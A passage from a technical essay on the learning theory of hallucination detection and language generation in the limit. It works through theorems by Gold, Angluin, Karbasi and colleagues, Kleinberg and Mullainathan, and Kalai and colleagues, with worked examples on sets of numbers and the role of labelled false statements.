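| 1 | 6 | 6 | Does not hallucinate | Does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | Does not hallucinate | Does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | Does not hallucinate | Hallucinates |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | Hallucinates (wrong) | Hallucinates |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Does not hallucinate | Hallucinates |
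| 6 | 2 | 2 | Does not hallucinate | Hallucinates |

At step 4, the detector's guess for K is still the multiples of 6, so it labels the output 4 as false. From step 5 onward, both columns are correct. Using the greatest common divisor is faster than using the smallest number, because the divisor reaches 2 as soon as 6 and 10 have both appeared. Either rule is enough to prove that detection is possible.

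The example does show a real difficulty for a learner that only discards inconsistent candidates. ℕ belongs to the collection as the multiples of 1, and no stream will ever contradict it, so such a learner can never rule it out. Karbasi and colleagues correctly make this point when they return to the example to explain their proof. But other strategies do work. In this collection ℕ has the tell-tale {1}, so a learner can wait to guess ℕ until it sees the number 1. In the collection of sets with one missing number, ℕ has no tell-tale, so no such strategy is available.

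Lange and colleagues report that if each string belongs to only finitely many candidates, then the collection of unions of up to k candidates is also identifiable, for any fixed k. The sets of multiples meet this condition because each number has only finitely many divisors. A detector therefore also exists when K may be a union of up to k of these sets, such as the set of all multiples of 4 or 6.

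### What "most collections" can mean

Karbasi and colleagues conclude from the theorem and the difficulty of identification that detection is impossible for most collections of languages. Charikar and colleagues similarly write that Gold ruled out identification for essentially any interesting collection that contains an infinite language. Neither phrase is precise, because Angluin's condition separates the collections that can be identified from those that can't but doesn't measure how common each kind is.

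There are as many identifiable collections of languages as unidentifiable ones, so counting can't show that either kind is rarer. Every collection with just one language is identifiable, and there are as many of these as there are sets of strings. Adding any one language to an unidentifiable collection gives another unidentifiable collection, so there are just as many unidentifiable collections.

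Detection is possible for most collections, in the sense that a randomly chosen collection has a detector with probability 1. Suppose a fair coin toss decides, for each candidate and each string, whether the string belongs to the candidate. For any two candidates, each string has a one in four chance of being in the first but not the second. There are infinitely many strings, so with probability 1 at least one such string exists. Because the list of candidates is countable, this holds with probability 1 for every pair at once. No candidate then contains another, so any finite part of a candidate serves as a tell-tale, and a detector exists.

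Realistic candidates, however, overlap heavily, and one often differs from another only by an extra fact or two. This kind of nesting makes detection difficult. "Most" is easier to defend as a claim about what happens as the collection grows. If a language lacks a tell-tale, adding more candidates cannot give it one, so if no detector works for a collection, none will work after any number of additions. But adding enough languages to an identifiable collection always makes it unidentifiable.

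An example from Lange and colleagues shows how natural such an addition can be. Suppose a collection contains the set of all strings and every set with exactly one string. This collection is identifiable because the learner can guess the one-string set until a second string appears, then switch to the set of all strings. If we add every finite set of strings, the collection is no longer identifiable, by Gold's theorem.

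The theorem also covers only countable collections, and the equivalence can fail for uncountable ones. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* proves that no uncountable collection is identifiable.

The proof in this 2025 paper is by contradiction, but a simple counting argument gives the same result. A learner's guess depends only on the finite sequence of examples seen so far. There are only countably many such sequences, so a learner can make only countably many different guesses.

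Detection can still be possible when identification is not. For example, if someone tosses a coin forever, the true statements could be the correct reports of the opening tosses, such as "heads", "heads, tails" and "heads, tails, tails". Every infinite sequence of tosses is a possible world, so the collection of possible worlds is uncountable and no learner can identify it. But a true report determines every shorter true report. A detector can therefore take the longest true report it has seen, compare it with the model's reports of that length or shorter, and answer "hallucinates" if it finds a mismatch. It never raises a false alarm, and it finds any false report once it has seen a true one at least as long.

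### Missing information and undecidable questions

Several papers instead draw pessimistic conclusions about hallucination from the theory of what computers can compute. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a language model asked such questions must therefore sometimes refuse or be wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves formally that any standard model errs on infinitely many inputs if the correct answers are those to the halting problem, because otherwise one could turn the model into a program that solves it. Karpowicz describes a similar argument by Banerjee and colleagues, who reduce a model's detection of its own hallucinations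 to the halting problem.

The text of a program determines whether it halts, but there is no general method for working out the answer. A hypothetical device that solved the halting problem would not help a detector in the framework of Karbasi and colleagues. A detector there can already be any rule that assigns verdicts to finite data, whether or not a computer could follow it.

The collection with one missing number shows the difference because it involves no hard computations. Anyone can tell whether 7 belongs to ℕ without 5. The detector fails because of what the stream leaves out. Suppose that K is ℕ and that, after some finite part of the stream, the detector has settled on "does not hallucinate" and will keep that verdict whatever numbers follow. Some number i has not yet appeared, so the stream could continue as an enumeration of ℕ without i. The detector would then keep its verdict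 and be wrong. Faster processing of the same examples can't fix this. When K is the multiples of 6, finite data also leave several candidates open, but the arrival of 6 rules out every smaller candidate, so the detector can safely settle.

The computational obstacle can also occur alone. Suppose the collection contains a single language, the set of all correct statements about which programs halt. The detector has nothing to learn, because K is the only candidate, and it can check the model's outputs against K with membership queries. No actual program could answer all of those queries, but the framework assumes that the detector receives the answers.

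*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a different computability argument to prove that, for any computable language model, there is some computable set of correct answers on which the model errs infinitely often. Another program could give all of those answers, so no individual question is undecidable, but no single computable learner ends up right for every computable set of answers. A learner without computational limits could do so if it received the correct answer to each question in turn, because there are only countably many computable sets of answers and labelled examples are enough for any countable collection. The result therefore depends on the learner being computable, which Karbasi and colleagues do not require.

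Computation does matter to their theorem if the detector must run on a computer. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that tell-tales must not only exist but also be accessible to the learning algorithm. Both halves of the equivalence proof use only finitely many queries at each step, so they turn computable learners into computable detectors and computable detectors into computable learners. If a collection has tell-tales but no program can list them, a detector exists in principle, but no program can implement it. Detection fails for the regular languages even without computational limits, because some of them have no tell-tales at all. The same paper calls their identification information-theoretically impossible.

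If the obstacle is missing information, a little extra information may be enough to remove it. In the collection with one missing number, a correct answer to the question "Does K contain every number?" would make both identification and detection possible. If the answer is yes, K is ℕ. If it is no, the learner can keep guessing that K is ℕ without the smallest number it has not yet seen, and this guess will eventually be right. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) study how little extra information a learner needs in general to succeed against an adversary in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*.

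## Why producing true statements can be easier than checking a model

No detector works for the collection that contains ℕ and, for each number i, ℕ without i. Yet producing true statements for this collection is easy. At each step, a generator can output the number one above the largest it has seen, without ever determining whether K lacks a number. If K is ℕ, every output is correct. If K is ℕ without 12, the output is wrong only while 11 is the largest number seen, which ends after finitely many steps because the stream must eventually include a larger number.

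Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that something similar is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. In their game, the generator sees the next true statement wₜ at each step t and outputs a string aₜ. It *generates in the limit* if there is a step t* such that, for all t ≥ t*,

aₜ is in K and is not one of w₁, …, wₜ.

As in the detection game, the generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. Each language must be infinite because the generator would eventually run out of new members of a finite one.

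### The algorithm

Generating from the first candidate that contains every example so far can fail through over-generalisation. If that candidate strictly contains K, the generator may keep producing strings outside K forever.

If two candidates both fit the examples and one lies inside the other, the smaller one is the safer choice, because each of its strings belongs to both. A generator can't simply pick the smallest candidate that fits, since an infinite collection may contain smaller and smaller candidates without end. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each candidate only with the finitely many before it. They call Lₙ *critical* at step t if it contains all the examples so far and

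Lₙ ⊆ Lᵢ for every i < n such that Lᵢ also contains all the examples so far.

At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs that candidate's first member that has not appeared in the stream.

Suppose Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i, K is the set of even numbers, and the stream begins 12, 24, 36, 8, 4, 10.

| Step | Example | Candidates that fit, among the first t | Last critical candidate | Output |
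|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | L₁ | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 2 |
| 3 | 36 | L₁, L₂, L₃ | L₂ | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | L₁, L₂, L₄ | L₄ | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | L₁, L₂, L₄ | L₄ | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 2 |

At step 3, L₃ fits the examples but is not critical, because it does not lie inside L₂. At steps 4 and 5, the algorithm uses the multiples of 4. This is the wrong language, but its members are all even, so the outputs are correct.

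The proof that this always works has two parts. The first shows that K eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Let Lₘ be the first entry equal to K. As in the identification proofs, after finitely many steps the only earlier candidates that still fit are those that contain K, so Lₘ is a subset of each of them.

Second, by definition, if two candidates are critical at the same step, the later one is a subset of the earlier one. So once Lₘ is critical and among the first t candidates, the last critical candidate is Lₘ or a subset of it. Every output from then on belongs to K, although the algorithm may never settle on one candidate.

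This version must determine whether one infinite language lies inside another, which membership queries cannot always establish. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a version that needs only membership queries. It compares the candidates on the first m strings of the domain and increases m until it finds a new string to output. In their example, the fifth candidate appears to lie inside the earlier ones on the first 12 strings, but this containment fails at the 14th string, so the algorithm returns to the third candidate and outputs the 15th string. Each such change within a step moves to an earlier candidate, so only finitely many can occur before the algorithm outputs a string.

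For a finite collection, a generator can even meet a fixed deadline. In the earlier example, the collection contains two languages, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. No detector or identifier can meet a fixed deadline for this collection, but a generator that outputs new even-length strings is right from the first step. In general, some groups of candidates in a finite collection share only finitely many strings. Let m be the largest number of strings that any such group shares. After m + 1 different examples, the candidates that still fit must share infinitely many strings, and the generator can safely output any of those that are new.

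### Why a detector cannot do the same

A generator chooses which statements to make, so it can keep to those that are in K under every remaining possibility. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with the collection of all infinite arithmetic progressions of integers, including those that extend in both directions. No learner can identify these languages. But if 0 and 1,000 have both appeared, every progression that fits also contains 2,000, 3,000 and so on, and the generator can output those numbers forever. If K is the set of all integers, the generator makes no mistakes even though it omits nearly all of K.

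A detector cannot limit itself to easy cases because it does not choose the model's output set. If the model produces every integer, the detector has to determine whether every integer is true.

The generator's outputs can also become reliable even if the examples never guarantee that any particular output is correct. In a harder version of the example, each language is a one-way progression plus an arbitrary finite set of extra integers. All the examples seen so far might be extras, however many there are, so no new number belongs to every language that fits them. The generator can still take the two largest examples, i < j, and output j + (j − i). Since K has only finitely many extras, the two largest examples eventually always come from the progression, and every output from then on is correct.

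The guarantee therefore comes from how the algorithm works. Hallucination detection is equivalent to identification, so an outside test that works for arbitrary models exists only for identifiable collections, whereas the algorithm works for all countable collections of infinite languages.

But the guarantee applies to a procedure that keeps receiving examples, not to the model it produces at any particular step. Suppose a developer stops the algorithm at step t and releases a model whose output set is the last critical candidate. If t is large enough, the model does not hallucinate, but in general no one can tell whether t is large enough. In the collection with one missing number, if ℕ comes first in the list, stopping at step 1 gives a model that produces every number, the same model on which every detector for that collection fails.

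### How much of the truth a generator can cover

A model that outputs only the sentence "I am a language model" never hallucinates, as Kalavasis and colleagues point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. To rule out such solutions, they require *breadth*. The generator now produces a set of outputs at each step, and it has *exact breadth* if, from some step onward, this set together with the examples equals K.

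They proved that exact breadth is possible only for identifiable collections, provided that one can query whether a string is in the generator's output set. Any program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time meets this condition. The result holds because a generator with exact breadth would supply the labels that the learner lacks. Once the output set and the examples together equal K, the learner can tell whether any string is true by checking whether it is in either set. It can then identify K by the same method that works with labelled examples.

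In their later paper on characterizations, Kalavasis and colleagues removed the condition about queries. Their argument applies to any property, such as exact breadth, that an output set cannot have for two different languages at once. If some language L in the collection has no tell-tale, the adversary can work in phases, as in Gold's proof. In each phase, it enumerates a smaller candidate that contains everything shown so far until the generator has the property for that candidate. It then shows the next unseen member of L. If some phase never ends, the generator fails on the smaller candidate. If every phase ends, the stream enumerates L, but the generator infinitely often has the property for a different language and therefore lacks it for L.

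The same theorem covers some much weaker goals. A generator is *unambiguous* if its output set differs from K in fewer strings than from any other candidate language. Such a generator may make false statements and omit true ones, but unambiguous generation is still possible only for identifiable collections. For non-identifiable collections, no generator can guarantee a strictly lower hallucination rate on the true language than on every other candidate.

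*Approximate breadth* is easier to achieve because the output set must lie inside K but may omit finitely many of its members. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the collection satisfies a weaker form of Angluin's condition, which allows a smaller candidate to contain the tell-tale of L if that candidate lacks only finitely many members of L. The collection containing ℕ and every set formed by removing one number from ℕ satisfies this weaker condition. If ℕ comes first in the list and the other candidates follow in order of the number they lack, the last critical candidate is always either ℕ or ℕ without the smallest number not yet seen. A generator that uses this candidate as its output set eventually omits at most one true number and produces no false ones.

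The regular languages fail even the weaker condition. One counterexample is the set of all strings of the letter *a*. For any finite part of this set, the language consisting of that part and every even-length string of *a*'s is regular, but it omits infinitely many strings in the set.

The following table shows which countable collections of infinite languages allow each combination of omissions and false statements.

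| | No false statements | Finitely many | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing omitted | Identifiable collections | Weaker condition | All |
| Finitely many omissions | Weaker condition | Weaker condition | All |
| Infinitely many true statements included | All | All | All |

The right-hand column is easy to achieve because a generator can output the whole domain. The middle cell of the top row shows that detection can be impossible even when generation is easy. In the collection with one missing number, a generator that always outputs ℕ omits nothing and makes at most one false statement, but no detector can determine whether it makes one.

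In these results, the generator's output set may keep changing. Kalavasis and colleagues also study *stable* generators, whose output set eventually stops changing. This is closer to the detection game, where the model is fixed. A stable generator can achieve approximate breadth only for identifiable collections. They also found that for some collections, a stable generator cannot even produce infinitely many true statements without also producing false ones.

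The collection with one missing number has this problem, by an argument like the one about locking sequences. If K is ℕ, some finite sequence of examples must fix the output set, whatever numbers follow. If that output set is infinite, it contains a number i that has not appeared yet. The adversary can continue with an enumeration of ℕ without i, and the generator will keep i in its output set. So for this collection, the generator's advantage over a detector depends on being able to revise its output set forever.

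Negative examples remove all these limits. With labelled examples, a learner can identify any countable collection, and a generator can use the learner's guess as its output set. Once the guess is right, the generator has exact breadth and its output set stops changing.

### Allowing errors at a limited rate

The table counts omissions but doesn't give their share of K. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured coverage by listing the members of K in a fixed order and asking what fraction of the first n the generator ever outputs, as n grows. Panigrahi and colleagues report Kleinberg and Wei's result that, for every countable collection, a generator can cover at least half of K in this sense while making only finitely many errors. Half is the best possible guarantee when the generator may not repeat examples, because the adversary can show the other half first. This is much better than the arithmetic-progression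 example might suggest, but it still allows infinitely many omissions.

Panigrahi and colleagues studied whether generation becomes possible for more collections if a generator may make errors forever, as real models do, provided the long-run fraction of wrong outputs does not exceed some limit. Generation was already possible for every countable collection, but allowing errors makes it possible for more uncountable ones. This is true even if the limit is zero, so that errors continue but become ever rarer. For every positive limit, there is a collection that a generator can generate from at that error rate but at no lower one. There are also uncountable collections on which the adversary can prevent any given generator from producing a single correct string.

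Allowing errors can also increase coverage. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows this for streams that leave out part of K forever. Its generator outputs safe strings at most steps, but at rare steps, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, it outputs the next unused string from a list of the whole domain. It therefore eventually produces every true string that the stream leaves out. Many of these extra outputs may be false, but their share of all outputs approaches zero.

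If the stream shows only a tenth of K, an error-free generator can guarantee coverage of only a twentieth of K, while the generator with rare errors covers at least nine-tenths. If the stream eventually shows all of K, however, the guarantee remains one half. Strauss and colleagues prove that the generator can cover all of K while its error rate falls to zero if it may repeat examples in some fixed fraction of its outputs, however small.

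This does not contradict the result that exact breadth requires identifiability. The generator that covers all of K does so by eventually outputting every string in the domain, true or false. It outputs the false ones so rarely that they hardly affect the error rate, but it never determines which ones they are. Its complete output set is the same for every K, so the set contains no information about which statements are true.

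### A reduction in the other direction

In all these results, generating true statements is at least as easy as detecting hallucinations from true examples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved an inequality that seems to show the opposite, and they conclude that generating valid statements is harder than classifying statements as valid or not.

Their setting is a finite set of plausible strings, divided into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. The training data come from a distribution p that gives probability only to valid strings. After pre-training, the model has a distribution q, and its error rate err is the total probability q gives to E.

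The classification problem, which they call Is-It-Valid, uses labelled strings. Half are drawn from p and labelled valid, and half are drawn uniformly from E and labelled as errors. Any model can serve as a classifier for this problem: it classifies x as valid if q(x) > 1/|E| and as an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the fraction of strings that this classifier gets wrong. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

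where δ is the difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the set of strings above the threshold.

The proof considers the two kinds of classification mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error x, the model produces x with probability above 1/|E|. In the classification problem x has probability only 1/(2|E|), so x adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Valid strings that the classifier rejects lie below the threshold, and their total probability under p is twice what they add to err_iiv. The total probability the model gives to strings below the threshold differs from this by at most δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there can go to valid strings, because there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

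The inequality can be nearly tight, as when a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Every date has probability 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. It is right about the errors and wrong about the valid date, so err_iiv is 1/2. No string is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the inequality gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

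A model can classify perfectly and still generate badly, so the inequality does not hold in reverse. Suppose the model assigns probability 2/365 to the correct date and divides the rest equally among the other dates. Only the correct date is then above the threshold, so the classifier makes no mistakes, but the model outputs a wrong date more than 99% of the time.

### Why the two orderings are compatible

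The checking task that Kalai and colleagues call easier is different from the one that Karbasi and colleagues proved impossible. The Is-It-Valid problem includes labelled errors, while the impossibility theorem depends on the detector having no labelled errors. In the limit framework, adding these labels makes detection possible for every countable collection.

The requirements on the generator also differ. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, the generator may ignore nearly all of K. In the inequality, the term δ becomes large when a model avoids most of p in this way. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to every question, while the training data always give an answer. The model puts all its probability on a string that has probability zero under p, so δ is 1 and the inequality no longer implies any errors. δ is also large for a model that only repeats its training examples, if those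 examples make up a small part of p.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training nevertheless tends to make δ small. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by some common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would reduce the training loss. Training that reaches a local minimum should therefore bring δ to zero, if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are models straight after pre-training. A program that uses a database of correct answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would make no errors.

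With labels and coverage stated explicitly, the results in the limit framework fit together as follows. All the languages are infinite.

| Task | Examples | Countable collections for which it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Generate some true statements | True only | All |
| Generate with exact breadth | True only | Identifiable ones |
| Detect hallucinations | True only | Identifiable ones |
| Generate with exact breadth | Labelled | All |
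| Detect hallucinations | Labelled | All |

When both tasks use the same examples and the generator must cover every true statement, generation and detection are possible for exactly the same collections. Generation is easier only when the generator may leave out some true statements and there are no labels. The table has no row for the inequality of Kalai and colleagues, because the inequality concerns how often a model errs after a given amount of training, not whether the errors ever stop. On a finite set of strings, the look-up rule would be enough for detection in the limit. Kalai and colleagues study what happens before every true statement has appeared, when a model that imitates its training data has to give some probability to birthdays it has never seen.

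## Detection with labelled false statements

A detector that sees only true statements can't distinguish a true statement that hasn't appeared yet from a false one that never will. Labels remove this ambiguity because every false statement must then appear in the stream too, marked as false. Karbasi and colleagues use a very simple detector to prove that labels are enough.

### The theorem and its detector

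The game is the same except that the adversary shows a labelled enumeration (w₁, y₁), (w₂, y₂), …, where the label yₜ is 1 if wₜ is in K and 0 if it is not.

As before, a detector succeeds if its verdicts are correct from some step onward. A collection allows detection with negative examples if a single detector achieves this for every K in the collection, every G and every labelled enumeration. The theorem states:

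every countable collection of languages over a countable domain allows hallucination detection in the limit with negative examples.

The detector starts with the verdict "does not hallucinate". Whenever it receives a statement labelled "false", it checks whether that statement belongs to G. If so, it switches to "hallucinates" and keeps that verdict forever.

If G ⊆ K, G contains no false statements, so the detector never switches and every verdict is correct. If G contains a false statement x, then x arrives at some finite step with the label "false", because the stream covers the whole domain. The detector has switched by that step, and every verdict from then on is correct.

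Suppose K is the set of even numbers. The table shows the verdicts on three models.

| Step | Number | Label | Model produces the multiples of 4 | Model produces the multiples of 3 | Model produces every number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | True | Does not hallucinate | Does not hallucinate (wrong) | Does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 2 | 1 | False | Does not hallucinate | Does not hallucinate (wrong) | Hallucinates |
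| 3 | 2 | True | Does not hallucinate | Does not hallucinate (wrong) | Hallucinates |
| 4 | 5 | False | Does not hallucinate | Does not hallucinate (wrong) | Hallucinates |
| 5 | 3 | False | Does not hallucinate | Hallucinates | Hallucinates |
| 6 | 6 | True | Does not hallucinate | Hallucinates | Hallucinates |

The same rule works for the collection that contains ℕ and every set formed by removing one number from ℕ. Without labels, the adversary defeated every detector for this collection by withholding one number after another. With labels, if K lacks 12, the adversary can delay 12 but must eventually show it with the label "false", which reveals that a model producing every number hallucinates. If K is ℕ, the adversary never labels a number "false", so the detector never raises a false alarm.

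### An error in the proof

In the June 2025 revision of their paper, Karbasi and colleagues thank Evgenios Kornaropoulos for helping to correct an error in this proof. One posted version of the proof contains a mistake, presumably the one they mean. The detector in that version approves the model only if every statement labelled "true" so far is in G and every statement labelled "false" is not.

This rule fails on truthful models that omit some true statements. If K is the even numbers and G is the multiples of 4, the number 2 is labelled "true" but is not in G. The detector then reports a hallucination and never withdraws the report, although the model makes no false statements. It would also reject a model whose only output is the true sentence "I am a language model".

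The faulty rule tests whether G = K, but it should test whether G ⊆ K. Gold's learner makes the same two-way comparison when it discards candidates that disagree with the labels, which is correct there because the learner must find a language equal to K. The rule can be fixed by ignoring true statements that the model does not produce. The theorem is correct, and the half of the proof about models that hallucinate needs no change.

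### What the detector can do without

The theorem is stated for a countable collection of languages, but the detector uses neither the collection nor a guess about K. The proof therefore works for every subset K of the domain, even if the detector has no information about which subsets are possible.

Unlike detection, identification from labelled examples requires the collection to be countable. Gold's result, as Li and colleagues restate it, covers every countable collection. It cannot extend to the collection of all subsets of ℕ, which is uncountable, because no learner can identify an uncountable collection, with or without labels. With labels, detection is therefore strictly easier than identification.

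The detector can also ignore every true statement. A stream of false statements alone would produce the same verdicts, provided every false statement appeared in it. (If K is the whole domain, there are none, and the initial verdict is correct.)

A learner that tries to name K generally needs true statements as well. If K is the even numbers and the learner guesses the multiples of 4, no false statement will contradict the guess, because every odd number lies outside both sets. Only a true statement can show that a guess leaves something out. Detection requires only false statements because a hallucinating model includes too much, and false statements can show that.

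The detector also doesn't need unlimited computing power. At each step, it makes at most one query about G, and it only has to store whether it has already found a false output. The labels may still be hard to produce, as they would be for claims about which computer programs eventually stop, but the theorem assumes they are supplied.

### One change of verdict

The detector with labels changes its answer at most once. It reports a hallucination only after finding a false statement that the model can produce, so no later evidence can show that the report was wrong. Without labels, a detector can change its answer many times before it settles, and a report of hallucination may be a false alarm.

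Starting from the opposite verdict would be worse by this measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an observer who has seen only black ravens but maintains that a raven of another colour exists. If black ravens keep coming, the observer must eventually conclude that all ravens are black, and a white raven may then force a second change. Similarly, a detector might assume that a model hallucinates until it has seen 1,000 false statements that the model does not produce. If the model does produce the 1,001st, the detector has gone from a right verdict to a wrong one and back again. Waiting longer would not help, because any detector that eventually approves truthful models must do so after some finite number of statements, and if a model has infinitely many outputs, the first labelled falsehood among them may come later.

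The number of changes of verdict doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Someone choosing a model to give medical advice might reasonably treat it as unreliable until it had passed many checks, even if that meant one more change of verdict.

A verdict of "does not hallucinate", by contrast, may be correct from the first step without the detector ever being able to confirm it. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study the corresponding problem for generators in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*. They call generation *certifiable* if the generator can recognise, after finitely many examples, that its current output set is valid for every candidate language that still fits the examples. They study this property because a developer needs to know when it is safe to stop training, and success in the limit gives no such signal.

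By the same standard, the detector can certify that a model hallucinates once one of the model's outputs is labelled false, because the model then hallucinates under every target that fits the data. It can't certify that a model doesn't hallucinate, because after any finite number of steps there is still some string that the stream hasn't labelled and the detector hasn't asked about. The detector can't rule out that this string is a false output of the model.

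Extra knowledge can sometimes let the detector confirm that a model is truthful. If the detector has a complete list of the model's outputs and the list is finite, it can do so once every item is labelled "true". Knowing the collection of possible targets can also help. Suppose the detector knows that K is either ℕ or ℕ without one number, and it sees 12 labelled "false". Then K must be ℕ without 12, so the model does not hallucinate if 12 is not in G. But if K is ℕ, any finite set of labels also fits ℕ without some number that has not yet been labelled, so the detector can never confirm that a truthful model with infinitely many outputs is truthful.

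Software testing is one-sided in the same way. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. So even a finite set of outputs can be too large to check one by one.

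Dijkstra concluded that establishing a mechanism's correctness requires examining how it works inside instead of treating it as a black box. The detector cannot do this, because it can only query which strings belong to G. Someone who knows how a system works may be able to prove more. For example, a program that takes all its answers from a correct calculator makes no arithmetical errors, and one can prove this without labelling any sums.

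### Labelling only what the model produces

A false statement outside G does not affect the verdict, because the detector queries G and finds that the model does not produce it. It is therefore enough to label the model's own outputs rather than the whole domain, as long as each output appears at some step. If any output is false, the detector will eventually see it labelled as false. The detector also no longer needs to query G, because every statement it sees is known to be an output.

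Labelling the model's own outputs can require far fewer labels than labelling all statements in order. Suppose K is the even numbers, the model produces the multiples of 1,001, and someone labels the numbers 1, 2, 3, … in order. The first 1,000 labels include 500 false statements, but the model produces none of them, so the detector finds a hallucination only at step 1,001. If the labeller instead goes through the model's outputs in order, the detector finds a hallucination at step 1, because the first output is 1,001, which is odd.

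Labels on true outputs don't change the verdict either, but the labeller can't skip those outputs, since nobody knows in advance which ones are false.

If the whole domain is labelled, the results apply to every model. In the example, a second model that produces the powers 3, 9, 27, … shares no outputs with the first, so labels on the first model's outputs don't help to assess it. A detector given the list that starts 1, 2, 3, … catches the second model at step 3. Similarly, developers who change a model so that it produces new statements need labels for those statements, unless an existing list covers them.

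Labels on one model's outputs may also be insufficient to identify K, even when there are only two candidates. If K is either the even numbers or the multiples of 4, and a model produces the multiples of 4, all its outputs are labelled true in both cases, so no learner could identify K from the labels. The detector doesn't need to identify K, because the model doesn't hallucinate in either case.

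### How many labels detection takes

For a model that hallucinates, the detector first gives the correct verdict at

the smallest t for which wₜ is in G and yₜ = 0.

The theorem guarantees that the first falsehood the model asserts appears at a finite position in the stream, but it puts no upper limit on that position. If K is the even numbers and the model produces the multiples of 3, the adversary can show a billion even numbers before it shows 3. Labelling only the model's outputs doesn't set a limit either, because the adversary can begin with 6, 12, 18 and so on.

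No detector can be guaranteed to detect a hallucination before one of the model's false outputs appears among the labelled examples. Until then, the labels also fit a target that contains all of the model's outputs. If nothing else is known about K, a detector that reported a hallucination at that stage would make the same report, wrongly, about a truthful model.

A detector would need at most one labelled example if someone chose the examples to help it. Mansouri and colleagues measure the difficulty of generation by the number of selected examples whose appearance guarantees success, whatever else the stream contains. By the same measure, detection requires one example for a hallucinating model, which can be any of its false outputs, and none for a truthful model. The only remaining difficulty is finding a false output among the true ones.

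Karbasi and colleagues do not establish how many negative examples reliable detection requires. The adversary can always delay the label the detector needs, so any finite bound depends on further assumptions about, for example, how the examples are chosen or how falsehoods resemble one another.

Practical detectors rely on new statements resembling the labelled examples they were trained on. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested several detectors using TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. It trained them on between 25 and 500 labelled examples, and also on a full training set. Two of them, DRIFT and SAPLMA, came close to their best performance with 250 examples, about 15% of the full training set. Another, LT-SVD, did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500.

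These figures do not estimate the number of labels in the theorem, because "best performance" means each method's best result on a finite test, not a correct verdict on everything the model can produce. Unlike the theorem's detector, the trained detectors also judge answers that nobody has labelled, and they can flag true ones or miss false ones. The theorem's detector raises no false alarms because it flags only statements already marked as false.

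## Incomplete, mistaken and alternative feedback

With complete and correct labels, a detector exists for every collection of languages. But real labellers omit examples and make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible with noisy negative examples and whether other kinds of feedback could replace labels. Short arguments settle some of these questions, and learning theorists had already answered others by the 2000s.

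### Missing labels

Even if every label is correct, letting the labeller leave out one false statement makes detection impossible again for the collection that contains ℕ and every set formed by removing one number from ℕ. For example, if K is ℕ without 12, the only false statement is 12. If the labeller leaves it out, the stream contains every other number, labelled "true", and the detector learns no more than it would from an enumeration of K. The adversary can then defeat every detector by withholding one number after another, as it did without labels.

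In a larger collection, which consists of all sets that contain all but finitely many natural numbers, much can depend on each negative example. *Learning from Informants* (2018) points out that a learner with full labels can identify these sets by guessing that K contains everything except the numbers labelled "false" so far. If one "false" label never arrives, this learner's guess will always contain a false statement.

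Missing labels do no harm if enough other labels support the same conclusion. One example is the collection that contains ℕ and, for each prime p, the set of numbers not divisible by p. No detector works for this collection without labels, because ℕ has no tell-tale. For any finite set of numbers, some large prime divides none of them. If K is the set of numbers not divisible by 7, then 7, 14, 21 and so on are all false. The labeller can omit any finite number of these, and the next one it labels will still rule out ℕ.

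More generally, suppose the labeller may omit up to m false statements, and whenever one candidate strictly contains another, the larger has more than m extra strings. A learner can then guess the first candidate that fits the data. True statements rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of K, and every earlier candidate that strictly contains K includes at least one string labelled false, which rules it out. A detector built on this learner can catch an unlabelled false output. For example, if the model's only false output is 7 and the labeller omits 7, the learner can still infer from the label on 14 that K excludes all multiples of 7.

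### Wrong labels

A wrong label is worse than a missing one, because it can make detection impossible even when there are only two candidates. Let K be either ℕ or ℕ without 5, and suppose the stream labels every number "true". These labels are all correct if K is ℕ, and only the label on 5 is wrong if K is ℕ without 5. A model that produces every number hallucinates only in the second case, but the data are the same in both, so no detector can be right in both. If the labeller could omit 5 but not mislabel it, a detector could assume that 5 is false until it appears with the label "true".

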